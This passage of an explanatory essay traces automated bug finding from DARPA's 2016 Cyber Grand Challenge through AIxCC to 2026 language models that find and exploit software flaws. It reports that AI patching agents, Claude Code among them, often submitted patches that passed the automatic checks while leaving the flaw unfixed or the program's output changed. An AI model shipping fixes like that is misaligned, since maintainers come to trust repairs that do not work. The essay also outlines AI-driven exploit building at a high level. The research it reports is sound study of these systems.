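According to Zhang and colleagues' slides, Rubeus used the decoy in 28 of the 32 services it replaced, and only one opponent avoided it completely. Two opponents gave up perfect proofs of vulnerability to attack it. Mayhem reportedly attacked the decoy several times and never scored against a Rubeus binary that contained it. The slides don't show how many points Mayhem missed because of the decoy, and Mayhem may not have had a working attack on those services anyway.

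The trick also hurt Rubeus, which finished fourth. Thompson (2018), in *Effects of a Honeypot on the Cyber Grand Challenge Final Event*, found that the code for steering around the decoy appeared to have a flaw, which crashed Rubeus's services many times and lowered their availability scores.

### Mayhem against human teams

The next day, Mayhem joined the annual capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention, where 14 human teams attacked each other's services and defended their own. It came last with 72,047 points, just behind a team with 73,368. The winner, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning, had 113,555. According to Brumley, who was also the winning team's faculty mentor, Mayhem was ahead of some human teams on two of the three days.

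A fault in the game software makes the result hard to interpret. In Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, Nighswander said that DARPA had worried about leaks from its own game software, so the DEF CON organizers built a separate version that was supposed to be compatible. It swapped the sender and receiver in the records of network traffic. Human players could spot and reverse the mistake, but Mayhem could not make sense of the data. Rebert spent a night fixing the problem, and Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

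The programs were also much harder. Nighswander estimated that there were a dozen or fewer, all very difficult, whereas the machines' contest had included many easy and medium ones. Mayhem therefore gained less from its ability to work on many programs at once.

Mayhem's best-known success was on LEGIT_00004, a service that kept a file system in memory. According to Security Boulevard's *Case Study*, the service's author had hidden a tricky memory leak there and didn't expect Mayhem to find it. Mayhem instead used an unintended bug that let an attacker write a single zero byte in the wrong place.

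Nighswander, playing for the Plaid Parliament of Pwning, said his team could use such a bug to crash the program but saw no easy way to take control of it. Mayhem's exploit changed the last byte of an address to zero, so the program restored the wrong variables, which made a second attack possible. Nighswander's team and others also copied some of Mayhem's patches, because they trusted machine-written patches not to contain a back door.

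Rebert concluded that machines are "not very flexible" and that the overnight repair showed the value of keeping people involved. Shellphish had combined people with its own machine and came tenth, but Rebert noted that one can't tell from such results whether the people or the machine deserves the credit. Williamson said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done without the setup problems.

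Brumley thought people were better at abstraction, intuition and inventing new kinds of attack, while machines offered precision, brute force and scale. Mayhem looked only for the kinds of flaw its developers had programmed it to find, but it could search far more software than people could check.

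## Machine-speed security and the step from contest to real software

Brumley had wanted to check software on that scale since long before the contest. His case for what he called "cyber-autonomy" rests on four premises, although he did not set them out as a list:

1. People write code faster than other people can check it.
2. Machines can find exploitable flaws without human help.
3. Defenders can run these machines first and fix the flaws before attackers find them.
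4. Machines can write and install patches as fast as attackers can build exploits.

Shortly before the 2016 final, Brumley wrote in a ForAllSecure post that "we produce software far faster than humans could check it manually", and that if computers could find vulnerabilities automatically, "the good guys could fix them first". In *The Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) went further and promised defense "within machine-scale time". DARPA had a similar goal. According to ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?*, Mike Walker put the average time before anyone notices a flaw at 312 days and wanted to cut it to minutes.

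Avgerinos's co-authored papers directly support only the claim that machines can find exploitable flaws. The 2014 *Communications* article doesn't predict that defenders will find the flaws before attackers do, and his dissertation argues for systematic checking on grounds other than how fast people write code. He helped write the 2018 article on Mayhem's patching in the contest, but he appears to have made no public statement of his own that machines can patch ordinary software as fast as attackers can exploit it.

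### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's warning

In August 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that automation might help attackers more than defenders. *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2016) summarized its reasoning. A program can find flaws fairly easily, but patching them automatically is harder, and some connected devices cannot accept updates at all. Few attackers would bother to hack old or obscure devices by hand, but automatic tools could let them attack these devices in bulk.

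ITPro reported that three EFF staff members, Nate Cardozo, Peter Eckersley and Jeremy Gillula, expected tools that would "automatically write and launch exploits". They called DARPA's contest "very cool" and did not ask the agency to stop, but they wanted researchers to think through the worst cases in advance, as biologists do before working with dangerous organisms.

The contest could not settle this disagreement because installing a patch there required only one round offline. Outside it, a software maker has to accept and release the patch, and then every customer has to install it.

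### From DECREE to ordinary software

The contest programs also ran on DECREE, with its seven system calls. Goodman and Dinaburg (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne*, list Linux features that DECREE programs could not use, including files, threads and network sockets. Both work at Trail of Bits, a security firm whose system, Cyberdyne, found the second-most bugs in the qualifying event. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won DARPA's next contest, describes the 2016 setting as "a contrived computer architecture".

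Another objection is that the organizers had planted the flaws. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. LAVA, the tool that had planted most of the bugs, picks input bytes that the program hardly uses and adds code that corrupts memory when those bytes match a chosen value. Three of the programs (file, SQLite and tcpdump) also contained 50 previously reported natural bugs. The fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs in these three programs and none of the natural ones. Bundt and colleagues suggest this is because LAVA plants bugs close to the code that most inputs reach, while natural bugs tend to be further away.

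The study shows that scores on planted bugs can be very misleading, but it did not test DARPA's programs, which were written by hand and also contained natural flaws. In the conference talk *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) said that half of the 2016 challenges had vulnerabilities their designers didn't know about.

Trials on ordinary software are better evidence. In 2017 Ned Williamson of the winning team tried Mayhem's methods on objdump, a tool that displays the contents of binaries. According to his post for ForAllSecure, he chose it because others had already fuzzed its main library heavily and almost stopped reporting new bugs. Any bugs Mayhem found would probably be ones that existing fuzzers had missed.

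Mayhem found more than ten bugs in about 60 hours on one workstation. The post lists 12 entries in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known vulnerabilities. Three of the flaws corrupt memory, eight may reveal memory contents and one only causes a crash. Williamson did not report running an ordinary fuzzer for the same time, so the trial doesn't show how much symbolic execution added. The trial wasn't autonomous defense, since Williamson sorted and reported the crashes each morning and the library's maintainer wrote the patches.

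In August 2016, Mozilla's fund for open-source security paid Trail of Bits to audit zlib, a widely used compression library, using its contest system, Cyberdyne. Cyberdyne could only test DECREE programs, so the team had to rebuild zlib for DECREE, which required zlib's source code. They also had to write substitutes for the missing Linux features and small programs that called zlib's functions. After this manual work, the search ran by itself, and the audit cost thousands of dollars less than a human one.

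Cyberdyne found no memory-safety flaws, and Goodman and Dinaburg concluded that the code they assessed was "highly unlikely" to contain any. Their coverage figures support this conclusion better for some parts of the code than others. The tests ran 98.3% of the lines in one file where earlier flaws had occurred, but only 44% of the lines in deflate.c, which compresses data.

### What ForAllSecure sold

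ForAllSecure's largest known customer was the US military. In the company's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense*, Brumley announced a contract that let any defense or intelligence organization buy Mayhem, up to a total of $45 million. Simonite reports in *This bot hunts software bugs for the Pentagon* that the Army, Navy and Air Force had all used it. In one trial, Mayhem took minutes to find a flaw in the control software of a passenger plane that also has a military version. The manufacturer confirmed and fixed the flaw.

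Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects websites, tried Mayhem on its image-resizing software. Mayhem altered sample photos until one crashed the program, and Cloudflare then made Mayhem a standard tool. These cases show that Mayhem could find flaws in important software, but neither account gives the total number of flaws customers found or compares Mayhem with a free fuzzer on the same programs.

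In the contest, Mayhem had found flaws, patched them and decided when to act. The commercial version concentrated on finding flaws, because early users in the military wanted that most. It kept fuzzing, symbolic execution and the requirement to prove every flaw it reported. Brumley set the offensive functions aside. The company used its experience testing patches to offer regression testing, which checks that a change to a program hasn't broken anything else.

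Although the company had won a contest for autonomous defense, it held back automatic patching from the tool it sold, leaving people to make the repairs. Brumley said the obstacle was legal, not technical, because lawyers thought customers who let Mayhem alter a vendor's program might break their license or lose their right to support.

Mayhem also worked only on Linux programs then. Ruoyu Wang, who had competed against it with Mechanical Phish, told Simonite that automatic tools still couldn't help much with complex internet services. He wanted the tools to recognize when they were stuck and ask a person for help.

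### AIxCC and real open-source projects

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the seven teams' code and the organizers' records. The two contests differed in most of their rules:

| | Cyber Grand Challenge final, 2016 | AIxCC final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Binaries written for DECREE | Source code of real C and Java projects |
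| Proof of vulnerability | Simulated takeover or data theft | A crash or similar error |
| Main test of a patch | Rivals' attacks | All teams' proofs, plus the project's own tests |
| Attacks on rivals | Yes | No |
| Language models | None | $50,000 of credit per team |
| Running time | Almost 10 hours | About 143 hours |

The organizers of both contests planted flaws, but AIxCC gave much more credit for fixing them. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of a flaw up to two, whereas machines in the 2016 contest often lost points when they patched.

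According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA had first announced 70 flaws and later corrected the number. No single system matched these totals. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reported finding 28 vulnerabilities and fixing 19.

At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Better technology probably explains only part of the improvement. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas, a member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug, writes that budgets in the semifinal were hundreds of times smaller. The organizers also deliberately made many of the final's C flaws easy to find, to test patching.

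The teams also found natural flaws. DARPA counted 18 flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues counted 25 flaws, 12 of them patched. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27 issues, some of which were not security problems. For example, the Apache POI project tells users to expect errors when it processes documents, so it does not treat such errors as vulnerabilities.

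DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task here means a successful submission, such as a proof or a patch, rather than a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 natural flaws. That total also covers the patches and the work of several systems finding the same flaws, so it is a poor guide to what one system would cost to run.

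### What fuzzing still did

Zhang and colleagues tested how many of the planted flaws ordinary fuzzing could find without language models. They gave each vulnerable test program 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, eight in C and 14 in Java.

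Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of these extra finds. The fourth-placed system, FuzzingBrain, made several of the finds using only basic fuzzing and language models. The models could read the source code and write inputs in complicated formats, such as spreadsheets. They could also work out what input would still trigger the flaw after the program had decompressed or decoded it.

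All seven systems still used fuzzers. In 42-b3yond-6ug's system, fuzzers searched for flaws, while language models mainly wrote starting inputs and patches. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes FuzzingBrain, which combined the two more closely. When a model wrote an input that failed to crash the program, the system put it in a shared folder, and a fuzzer tried variations on it. Mayhem's symbolic engine had helped its fuzzer in much the same way.

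Language models were still weak at exact calculation. The fuzzers and the contest systems both missed two flaws that required inputs to pass through encryption or a series of bit operations. The models tended to get these steps wrong, and Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the models' work with other tools. Avgerinos's suggestion that students combine language models with symbolic tools addresses the same weakness.

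Reliability mattered as much as method, as it had in 2016. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, mostly because its system kept working after the second- and third-place systems stopped. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

### Patches that pass the tests

A patch in AIxCC had to build, stop every known proof of the flaw and pass the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues examined how much these checks can miss. They gave two patching agents a working proof of each planted flaw. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was a simple agent specialized in security. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

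Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers found no correct patch for 20 of them. For the other agent, the figure was 26 of 57. Some patches limited how many times an endless loop could run instead of fixing its cause. Others stopped the crash but changed the program's output.

The two leading contest systems did better, with about 84% and 79% of their patches correct. The systems in third and fourth place got 32% and 23% right, largely because each submitted many bad patches for one or two challenges. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the results show why a maintainer would want to read a patch before installing it.

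### Language models in 2026

By 2026 a general-purpose model could do much of the work that teams had once built specialized systems to do. In January, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, an AI system from the company AISLE had found all of them. On April 7, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's new model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

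Mozilla then released a version of its Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. Mozilla's developers, quoted in *Firefox: The zero-days are numbered*, said they had found no type of flaw that people could find but the model could not. In 2014, Avgerinos and his co-authors described bugs deep inside a browser as out of reach for their tools.

Models also became much better at building exploits. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, argue that a crash is only the first step towards an exploit and that most tests of language models stop there. Their benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and awards credit for 16 abilities, from triggering a flaw to taking full control. In his 2026 talk, Brumley reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each triggered 39 of the flaws, and that Mythos used 30 of them to run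 arbitrary code. He gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 68% on that final step in the talk, but credited it with only two flaws in an article he published in May. The reason for the difference is unclear.

Brumley brought up the 2016 contest to warn that a test's designers may not know about every flaw in their own programs, not to use Mayhem as a baseline for these scores. He also described a system that turns newly found flaws into training exercises, and said it came out of a decade of work for DARPA. The system supplies some companies with up to 10,000 exercises a month, so Brumley now has a commercial interest in teaching models to hack. His reason for teaching them has hardly changed since 2016: people are producing more programs than ever, and someone has to check them "at machine speeds and scale".

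These results leave little doubt that machines can find exploitable flaws in important software. They also support the EFF's prediction about attackers. Anthropic expects people to need much less expertise to develop exploits as models like Mythos spread.

The evidence that defenders can go first is encouraging but covers only a few months. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the 21 organizations it studied disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. It also found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported across all software in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. The defenders found these flaws sooner than they otherwise would have, but the counts don't show whether attackers already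 knew about some of them. This head start also depends on a company choosing to give defenders access first.

Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of vulnerabilities. Anthropic used Mythos to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. By May 22, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and released 97 fixes. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the findings, a problem similar to Brumley's earlier worry that people could not check all the code.

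Smaller efforts have had a higher share of their findings fixed. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects after AIxCC and that maintainers had already patched 36. For the much larger Mythos search, Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* quotes Anthropic on the "relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them". The EFF had made almost the same point ten years earlier. These counts cover only fixes to a project's own code, and users remain exposed until they install the new version.
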